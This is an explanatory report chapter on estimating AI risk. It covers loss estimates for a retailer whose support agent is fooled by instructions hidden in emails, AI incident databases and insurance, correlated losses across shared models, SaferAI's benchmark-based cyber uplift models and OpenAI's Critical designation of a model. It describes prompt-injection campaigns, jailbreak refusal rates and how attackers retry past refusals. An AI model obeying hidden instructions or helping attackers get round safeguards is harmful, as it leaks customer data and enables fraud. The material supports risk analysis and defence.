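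## Where do attack frequencies and loss sizes come from, and how far can the result be trusted?

The retailer's estimate of $42,000 a year depends on 20 campaigns a year and a 5% chance of a $400,000 secondary loss. The security test did not provide these figures, so an analyst has to find them elsewhere. Records of past events are most useful when they include a denominator, which is the number of systems, policies or emails among which the events occurred. An analyst needs it to turn a count of attacks into a frequency.

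| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own logs | Attacks and losses that staff recognised | Attacks nobody noticed; losses too rare to have happened yet | Yes: emails handled, months in service |
| AI incident databases | Harms that reached the news or a volunteer | Private, minor and gradual harms; nearly all costs | No |
| Breach reports and surveys | Security incidents that somebody investigated or disclosed | Most failed attacks; often, whether AI played a part | Rarely |
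| Insurance claims | Losses that policyholders claimed | Losses below the deductible or outside the policy | Yes: policies in force, but AI losses are seldom separate |
| Expert judgement | Nothing directly | Whatever the experts don't know | Only the one in the question |

### The company's own logs

The best evidence of how often attackers write to the retailer's agent is in the retailer's own email. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls companies' own audit data the most direct way to get the denominators that public databases lack. It also recommends logging near misses, which are failures caught before they do harm. At the retailer, five campaigns a year succeed but only 1.5 end in a loss, so a log that includes near misses would contain more than three times as many successful attacks as a log of losses alone.

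Staff can record only the attacks they recognise, but two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many they missed. In an invented example, one employee searches last year's email for hidden text and finds 12 campaigns. Another works backwards from suspicious refunds and finds ten, six of which the first search also found. The first search found 60% of the campaigns in the second. If it found 60% of all campaigns, there were 12 / 0.6, or 20. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the searches are independent. That is doubtful here because both would miss a campaign with no hidden text and no refund, so the true number is probably higher.

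Even if a count of 20 campaigns in a year misses none, it is consistent with an underlying rate of about 12 to 31 a year, assuming campaigns arrive independently. The range for next year should be wider, because the rate may change.

Logs are much less useful for estimating rare losses. If the retailer has gone three years without a large leak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one large leak a year at 95% confidence. That limit is more than ten times the retailer's estimate of 0.075 large losses a year. Its own history therefore can't confirm the estimate, and the retailer has to look at what has happened to other companies.

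### Why reported incidents are not a rate

Two of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. The counts differ largely because the two collect incidents differently. Human editors review submissions to the volunteer database, 84% of which came from 123 named contributors. The OECD's software collects news articles and may count two articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart.

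A database can therefore overcount reports while missing most of the harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots were linked to suicide or self-harm. They found 77 entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. From figures published by OpenAI and others, they estimated that chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million US conversations that year. That estimate is rough, and most of those conversations presumably led to nothing a journalist could report, but the 77 entries give no indication of that scale.

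Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of incidents depends on how many systems are in use, how often each causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful incidents per agent | 5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reported incidents | 5 | 20 |

The number of reports quadruples even though each agent has become half as likely to cause harm. Dividing the reports by the number of agents gives 0.5% in both years, which is far too low. It also hides the improvement, because people became more likely to report harm.

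The rate of driverless-car crashes in the United States is easier to estimate because companies must report certain crashes to the government. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The 2025 mileage is the least certain of these figures, because they extrapolated it from one company's announcements and the average of two estimates of its market share (49% and 68%). Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. The conclusion that driving became safer per mile is therefore more reliable than the exact 2025 rate.

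No comparable record of use exists for customer-support agents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla (39 incidents) and Facebook (36) as the most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database. They could lead the list because their systems are dangerous, because they have many users or because journalists watch them closely. An analyst who has to use such a count can still estimate a range for the true number of incidents. If ten incidents are on record and between 50% and 95% of cases go unreported, the true number is between 20 and 200.

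Incident databases are even less useful for estimating costs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclosed in their filings. When a company disclosed nothing relevant, the comparison can't show whether the incident cost nothing or the company didn't report the cost. Public databases also lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so the retailer often can't tell whether an incident involved an agent like its own.

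### Breach reports and the cost of an AI incident

General reports on data breaches contain many more cases. The telecoms company Verizon publishes one each year, using data from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and others. Mengesha and colleagues tried to use Verizon's report to estimate how often AI-enabled attacks cause breaches at large financial firms, but gave up. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who contributed data. Most of the sector's breach records did not include the firm's size.

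Almost every recorded incident at the large firms was a breach, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally. FAIR's threat event frequency includes failed attacks, so a dataset like this can't supply it.

Many people use IBM's annual survey to estimate costs. IBM (2026) reports an average of $4.99 million per breach, and says that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. But all 602 organisations in the survey had suffered a breach, so the 20% isn't the chance that a company will have an AI breach in a year. To get that chance, the analyst would have to multiply the 20% by the share of all companies that suffer a breach in a year, which the survey can't show. If that share is 2%, the result is 0.4%, and if it is 20%, the result is 4%.

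IBM's figure for AI incidents is also hard to interpret because two IBM sources apply it to different events. The press release gives $6 million as the average cost of AI-enabled breaches, which mostly involved deepfake impersonation and malware. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure as the average cost of model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data from a model. Neither description refers to instructions hidden in an email.

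According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey also found that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. That doesn't show that the tools caused the incidents. If staff at most companies use such tools, many incidents will involve them anyway.

The choice of cost figure has a large effect on the loss estimate. If the retailer replaced its $400,000 secondary loss with IBM's average of $4.99 million, its expected annual loss would rise from $42,000 to about $386,000. IBM's average comes from breached organisations in 17 industries, and a leak of a few customers' records from a small shop may cost far less. The retailer would do better to estimate its own likely costs from the number of customers it would have to notify, the price of legal advice and the hours of staff time.

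General data are still more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of an AI incident can often be extrapolated from similar incidents without AI. Customers whose records have leaked need the same notification letter whether the thief fooled an agent or stole a password. But incidents without AI provide no similar basis for estimating how often agents are fooled.

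### What insurers know

Insurers know how much each claim cost and how many policies they sold, so they can calculate both the size and the frequency of claims. But few can pick out the claims that involve AI. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company with a commercial interest in AI insurance, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning it sat in policies that never mention AI but may cover its losses. For example, the law firm Fenwick says that cyber policies could cover a data breach involving an AI system, and technology liability policies could cover software errors.

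Insurers have started to exclude such losses. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published a set of optional exclusions in July 2025. One form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from the insurance agents' association Big "I". A narrower form, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The definition of generative AI covers any model that is trained on data and can create content, which would include the retailer's agent.

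Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* cites a count of 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there had been none. Insurers moved quickly, but this is another count without a denominator, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many policies contain it. Reported approval rates also differ. Trout and colleagues put approvals at over 80%, while Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* gives over 41%, with less than 1% rejected. Pending filings may explain the gap.

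These exclusions matter less to the retailer than they may seem to, because they apply to general liability policies and a refund to a fraudster is not an injury or damage to property. The retailer needs to check its cyber policy for terms on AI, and whether any of its policies covers money that its own software pays out by mistake.

Some insurers now cover AI explicitly, either through an addition to an existing policy or in a separate one. Trout and colleagues describe separate policies for failures such as false output, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. They consider these policies expensive and often narrow, but expect them to produce the claims data that the market lacks.

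Until then, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests in place of a loss history. They recommend audits, tests under normal conditions and red teaming, repeated often, since a yearly questionnaire is soon out of date. Their proposed price is roughly:

premium = expected loss × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the design of the system, the industry, and the chance that many customers will claim at once. If the retailer's expected loss is $42,000, the adjustments multiply it by 1.5 and the profit margin is 20% of the premium (both invented figures), the premium is $78,750. The retailer therefore shouldn't read a quote as an estimate of its expected loss. Some quotes may not be based on an estimate. In *Modelling cyber risk*, a pre-2018 Risk.net article on banks, John Elbl of the catastrophe-modelling firm Air complained that many cyber insurance underwriters just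 named a price for a given limit.

This proposal uses tests under normal conditions to measure how often a system fails. It also uses red teaming to set an upper bound on how bad a failure can be, but red teaming only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers found. If they make the agent leak 1,000 records, another team might make it leak the whole database. Only a limit outside the model, such as a cap on how many records the agent can open, sets an upper bound.

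### The dispute over FAIR

Inputs that records can't supply come from people's judgement, and critics of FAIR think this undermines the result. In *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, describes modelling the loss from a particular cyber event as "at best, a guess". A risk manager in the same article says that defences are only as good as their weakest link, so losses don't fall steadily as a bank adds controls. A bank with poor defences may also escape attack because it looks strong. FAIR's supporters reply that it helps banks decide which threats to deal with first.

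*Quantify AI Risk to Support Confident, Data-Driven Decisions*, a page from Kovrr, which sells a rival model, makes a similar criticism about AI. Kovrr accepts that FAIR's division into frequency and magnitude suits AI, but objects that there is little loss history to estimate from and that estimates become outdated quickly as companies change their tools. Kovrr says its own model takes its numbers from data instead, but a shortage of AI loss history would be a problem for that model too.

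Defenders of FAIR rightly argue that a range of $10,000 to $170,000 shows how unsure the analyst is, while the label "High" does not. However, the analyst also has to guess the ends of the range. If the retailer's analyst had chosen a maximum of 160 campaigns a year instead of 80, the mean under the PERT distribution would have risen from 27.5 to about 41, and the expected loss from $58,000 to $86,000. The retailer has never had a year with 80 campaigns or 160, so its records can't show which maximum is better.

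Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could check whether analysts who have had calibration training, such as the betting exercise the Open Group recommends, give 90% ranges that contain the true value nine times out of ten. They could also give several analysts the same facts and compare the answers, or compare old forecasts with later losses. Lebo and Wan claim that FAIR-AIR brings consistency and objectivity to AI risk, but they offer none of this evidence. Their case study doesn't calculate a loss, so there is no forecast to check. Kovrr's page reports no such checks either. A company choosing between the two methods should ask both sides for this evidence.

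Forecasts of rare losses are hard to check at a single company. The retailer expects 0.075 large losses a year. Its chance of going ten years without one is 47% if that rate is right and 22% if the true rate is twice as high. Ten years without a large loss would therefore only about double the odds in favour of the lower rate. With 200 such retailers, one year might be enough to tell the two rates apart, because the forecast implies about 15 large losses and double the rate implies about 30.

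The retailer can check other parts of its estimate sooner. After a year, it can see whether the number of campaigns fell between 5 and 80. It can also ask a second analyst now to make an independent estimate from the same records. If the second estimate is $400,000 instead of $42,000, the retailer learns how much its figure depends on who produced it. It learns less if the two estimates agree, because both analysts may have read the same reports and made the same mistake.

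### Losses that arrive together

The comparison across 200 retailers works only if their losses are independent, which is doubtful if their agents run on the same model. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide over 80% of the models that businesses connect to their own software. Shared applications create the same problem. For example, researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, that affected every Agentforce agent and could have exposed customers' data. Losses may also share a legal cause, such as a court ruling that increases the liability of every company that uses agents.

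Suppose an insurer covers 100 retailers, each with a 5% chance per year of a single $400,000 loss. The expected total loss is $2 million a year (100 × 5% × $400,000). Suppose also that in 4% of years somebody finds a weakness in the AI model that all the retailers use, and each retailer has a 50% chance of a loss that year. In other years, the chance is 3.125%. The average chance is still 5% (0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 3.125%), so the expected total doesn't change.

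| Total loss for 100 retailers (invented) | Independent losses | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2 million | $2 million |
| Median year | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| 95th percentile | $3.6 million | $3.2 million |
| 99th percentile | $4.4 million | $21.2 million |
| Chance of more than $10 million | Practically zero | 4% |

An insurer that added up 100 separate estimates would get the right mean but understate the one-in-100-year loss by a factor of almost five. The shared weakness also makes the median and the 95th percentile lower than they would be with independent losses, so an insurer could have a long run of good results and conclude that it was charging too much.

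Adding customers doesn't solve the problem. If n companies each have a probability p of a loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then:

variance of the number of losses = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With independent losses, ρ is zero and the last bracket is 1. In the example, ρ is about 0.18 and the bracket is about 19. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in claims data, would double the variance for 100 companies and multiply it by about 101 for 10,000 companies.

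Nobody has the records to estimate the 4% and the 50%. Trout and colleagues report that attacks that could hit agents everywhere at once have so far only been demonstrated, with no major loss. They add that many developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that frequent updates remove old flaws. A backup helps if the main model stops working, but it helps less against an email that fools both models. In the competition described earlier, one contestant's template worked on nine models.

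For the retailer, the chance of a loss is 5% in both columns, but its insurance may not pay out in the bad year. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the model provider, because a single failure could produce more claims than they can pay. They warn that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. A retailer that expects to claim should therefore keep detailed records of what its agent read and did.

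### When a poor estimate is good enough

A loss estimate with poor inputs can still support a decision if every plausible set of inputs favours the same option. The retailer can test whether this is true for the ownership checks, which it expects to cut the share of campaigns that succeed to 5%. To estimate the yearly saving, it multiplies the number of campaigns per year by the drop in the success rate, the share of successes that end in a loss, and the average loss.

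| Input (all invented) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns a year | 5 | 80 |
| Drop in success rate | 14% to 5% | 40% to 5% |
| Successes that end in a loss | 18% | 54% |
| Average loss | $4,000 | $320,000 |
| **Saving a year** | **$324** | **$4.8 million** |

The highest saving is about 15,000 times the lowest, so the estimate is nearly useless as a forecast. But if the checks cost $300 a year, the retailer should add them, because even the lowest saving is more than that.

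Whether the checks are worth buying at their actual price of $15,000 depends on the inputs. In the earlier calculation, they pay for themselves with nine campaigns a year, assuming an average loss of $28,000. With an average loss of $4,000, it would take 63 campaigns a year. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest values at once, so the checks are probably still worth buying. But that is a judgement about the inputs, and the retailer should tell its board which of them would change the answer.

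Buying insurance is a harder case. Suppose an insurer offers to cover the secondary loss for $25,000 a year. The retailer can't tell from its estimate whether that price is good. Its best estimate of the loss is $30,000 a year, which assumes a 5% chance of a secondary loss. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $6,000, and if it is 15%, the expected loss is $90,000. The retailer might buy the policy anyway if a $400,000 loss would ruin it. That decision depends much less on the exact probability than on the size of the loss and whether the policy covers it.

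The insurer can't use its estimate to decide how much money to hold for a one-in-100-year loss, because the estimate is either $4.4 million or $21.2 million depending on how likely a shared weakness is, which nobody knows. It could instead limit how many customers it covers on any one model. If it covered 25 such retailers for up to $400,000 each per year, it would never pay out more than $10 million a year on that model, however likely the weakness is.

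## How are tests of what a model can do for attackers turned into estimates of harm?

The losses discussed so far are the retailer's own, but criminals can also use a model to attack other people. Testers can measure whether the model solves hacking puzzles or finds flaws in software, but not how much money criminals will take with its help. Analysts have to estimate that from the test results and a lot of other information.

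### Why a benchmark score isn't a risk estimate

Cybench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. A language model that solves 22 of them scores 55%, regardless of how many criminal groups use it or whether their victims keep backups, though both affect how much harm it causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

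Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate harm by multiplying three quantities: how often a harmful chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. A model's skill may affect all three, but its test score doesn't measure any of them.

A model's test score can rise without much effect on harm. Suppose a gang already breaks into more companies than it has time to extort. A model that is better at breaking in would add little to the gang's income, however well it scored on Cybench.

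### A pilot study of one step

In March 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a pilot study of one step in the corporate attack described at the start. At this step, the criminals have already got in by deceptive email and need to develop and deploy working malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had put the criminals' chance of success at 25% without a language model. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance with one.

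Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts had to assume it was the hardest puzzle the criminals' model could solve. They spent seven and a half minutes reading a description and making an estimate, five minutes discussing it in their group, and two and a half minutes revising it. This is a short version of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which experts use the discussion to clarify the question and share evidence. They don't have to agree, and the researchers combine their answers mathematically.

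Nine of the twenty invited experts took part. Two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so the results for the three hardest puzzles come from five people. The averages below use their published final answers.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve (fastest human team) | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
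| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But for the hardest puzzle in the study, three of the five experts gave final answers of 70% or 75% and the other two said 38%, so the published range is a compromise that includes none of their answers.

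Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought real malware development is messier than a competition puzzle and few criminals know how to use a language model well. If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected harm would be 2.9 times as high using Group A's average and 1.5 times as high using Group B's.

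The discussions probably made each group more uniform. On the four-hour puzzle, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. On the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B moved from 75% to 30%. The five answers may therefore amount to little more than two independent opinions.

The pilot had other limits. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Participants weren't told how strong the company's defences were, or whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. A long solving time can also mean that a puzzle is tedious rather than hard.

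The experts also assumed that the criminals could get the model to cooperate. To allow for safeguards, an analyst would have to add the probability of access:

chance of success = access × chance with the model + (1 − access) × chance without it

If half of the groups could get past the safeguards (an invented figure), the 58% for the hardest puzzle would fall to about 42%.

Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't settle the disagreement, because the experts disagreed about what the puzzles show. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model. That is a sensible response to Group B's objection, though volunteers in such a study may not represent criminals well.

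### From one step to nine scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI applied a fuller version of the method to nine complete scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept combinations that were realistic, had been common in the past, differed from one another and seemed likely to get worse with AI. The nine scenarios include deceptive email from amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state. Because the team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, the results don't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

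The team then split each attack into stages using the 14 tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, including a tactic only if failure there would end the attack. Each stage either succeeds or fails, and the attack works only if every stage succeeds. This keeps the number of estimates manageable but leaves out partial success, such as when an attacker gets in but leaves traces that later help the victim.

The researchers then estimated a baseline of what attackers achieve without useful help from AI. They used data from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and had an expert review each scenario. Like the retailer's logs, these data omit unnoticed attacks, and attackers rarely publish their failures.

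The researchers reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench to represent AI's abilities. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers linked each uncertain factor in a scenario to one of the two benchmarks and ranked the tasks by difficulty. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, though deceptive email is central to some of the scenarios. For stages that depend on such email, an expert has to guess from a model's technical skill how well it would write a convincing message.

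The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to provide estimates. For every factor and every level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They did this twice, with a discussion in between. One scenario has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 judgements in each round. The process takes weeks or months.

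The human experts therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The final step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others, with a probability distribution for each quantity. Here, arrows lead from the benchmark results to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the stages of the attack and the damage. When an analyst enters a different benchmark result, the network recalculates the expected damage.

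For the chance that an attack succeeds, the network multiplies the chances for its stages:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ means that the first stage succeeds, B is the benchmark result, and the vertical bar means "given". Each expert estimates the chance that a stage succeeds, assuming the attack has reached it.

The complete calculation is:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

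The next table works through an invented scenario.

| Factor (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6% | 10% | 1.67 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$12 million** | **$33 million** | **2.75** |

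The expected damage nearly triples, even though no single factor doubles. Errors compound in the same way, so modest overestimates of four factors can produce a large overestimate of the damage.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' uncertainty into the estimate, as in a FAIR analysis, except that each simulated case uses one expert's values for all the factors. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and their success rate, while another expects no change in either. The first expert's forecast implies four times as many successful attacks and the second's implies no change, so the average is 2.5 times as many. Averaging each factor first would give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and would hide the first expert's forecast of a fourfold increase.

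### What the nine models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for deceptive email from amateurs, where AI can help write personalised messages and collect information about recipients. The estimates were even higher for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

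Comparing the logarithms of the ratios shows how much each factor contributes to an increase, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the invented example above, the chance of success accounts for about half of the increase, the number of attempts for 22%, the number of groups for 18% and the damage for 9%. This breakdown is a case of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

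None of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because the simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would increase the risk of police detection. Within the attack, AI tended to help most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The results didn't show that AI consistently helps beginners more than experts, or clearly indicate that it lets ransomware gangs move on from small companies to large ones.

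In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers had the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts' rationale was that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. This is possible, but Murray and colleagues also point out that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, a flaw that can lower the average even when the best guess rises.

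In an invented example, the baseline for a factor has a most likely value of 2, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 21. Under the PERT formula used earlier, the mean is (1 + 8 + 21) / 6, or 5. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to 3 but gives a range of only 2 to 4, and the mean becomes 3. The most likely value has risen by half, but the mean has fallen by 40% because the new range leaves out the high values. The decreases in the two scenarios are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

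### Human and simulated experts

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario for small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often much lower, by up to 70%.

These differences multiply, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times larger. If the simulated estimates were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, those results are also too low by human standards.

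Human experts' estimates aren't necessarily right, though. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average ought to be less sure and give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The simulated experts also made errors, sometimes giving a lower estimate for a harder task even though they had been told that the AI system could do all the easier tasks too.

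Even if the two kinds of expert agreed, only a comparison with real attacks could show whether they were accurate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the method that there are few data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. In principle, though, the models' predictions can be tested. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change over the following years, its developers will have to explain the difference.

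### How this compares with FAIR

SaferAI's calculation has nearly the same structure as a FAIR analysis, but it describes a whole class of victims instead of one company.

| FAIR | SaferAI's models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | Number of attackers × attempts per attacker | Covers attacks on all targets of one type |
| Susceptibility | Chances of success at each stage, multiplied | Follows the attacker's path; FAIR compares the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences |
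| Primary loss | Damage per successful attack | Counts harm to the victims, not to the model's developer |
| Secondary loss | No separate factor | Any later reactions have to fit into the damage figure |
| Expected annual loss | Expected annual damage | Calculated both with and without AI, to find the uplift |

The retailer's success rate is used directly to estimate susceptibility, while a benchmark result can change every factor in SaferAI's models, including the number of people who decide to become attackers. These changes come only from an expert's opinion, not from a formula.

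The choice of unit matters here, as it did for the retailer's emails and campaigns. Murray and colleagues define an attack as having a single target, and point out that one campaign may send emails to thousands of targets.

An uplift estimate could be useful in a FAIR analysis. If AI tools increased the number of fraud campaigns by half (an invented figure), the retailer would face 30 a year instead of 20, and its expected annual loss would rise from $42,000 to $63,000. However, none of the nine scenarios involves false refunds, and an uplift estimate for ransomware might not apply to them.

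The nine models also hold defences constant. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. They may be right at first, but companies that suffer heavy losses will spend more on security, which would make the long-run estimates too high. On the other hand, the models treat the factors as independent, as FAIR does, so they leave out the extra criminals whom a more profitable attack would attract.

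An analyst could avoid these problems by describing the AI system to experts and asking them to estimate the total damage directly. The experts could then allow for every reaction they think matters. But each might have a different scenario in mind, and nobody could tell from their estimates which stage of an attack to defend. SaferAI's researchers would like to compare the two approaches but haven't yet done so.

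### When models outgrow the benchmark

The method can forecast the effect of abilities that no AI system has yet, because experts can imagine a model that solves tasks beyond the current best. When the researchers ran their calculations in October 2025, the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The forecasts can't go beyond the hardest task on the list, so the method couldn't distinguish a model that solved every task from an even stronger one.

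SaferAI's researchers have since conceded that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They were responding to the objection that one can learn little from benchmark scores about the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 model. They are working to add tests in simulated networks, analysis of what models do during tests, and records of real incidents.

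OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model show how quickly a benchmark can stop being informative. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which a fixed list of tasks would not have recorded.

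### Thresholds without a loss estimate

Developers mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and attach safeguards to each, rather than estimating harm before they decide what to do about a capable model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

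In a notice dated 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Besides the benchmark results, it cited expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and combined them into working attacks.

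Finding a real, previously unknown flaw is strong evidence of ability because it is much closer to what attackers do than solving a puzzle. Deciding whether the results meet the threshold still takes judgement, since the announcement describes one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Another company could apply the same wording to the same results and decide to wait for more evidence.

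Because of the designation, OpenAI in August paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards for a model like this even when only the company's own staff use it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly flag ordinary users' legitimate activity and slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

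OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Neither the threshold nor the announcement gives the number of likely attackers, the damage they might do or the amount of harm that would be acceptable, so an outsider can't check whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by a factor of almost five.

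Dividing the expected harm by five as well would be a mistake, because criminals can try again after a refusal or may turn to another company's model. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time. On the other hand, OpenAI has further safeguards outside the model that could reduce harm by stopping requests the model would have answered. The system card describes a test that is more useful for estimating risk, in which Astra passes only if it resists every attempt in a series.

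The great advantage of a threshold is speed. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. An expert study would have taken weeks or months and might have produced a range too wide to act on. The retailer similarly decided that one reproduced theft of customer records would trigger its strictest response, whatever the success rate. Acting on evidence of capability alone is reasonable when the possible harm is very large and hard to reverse.

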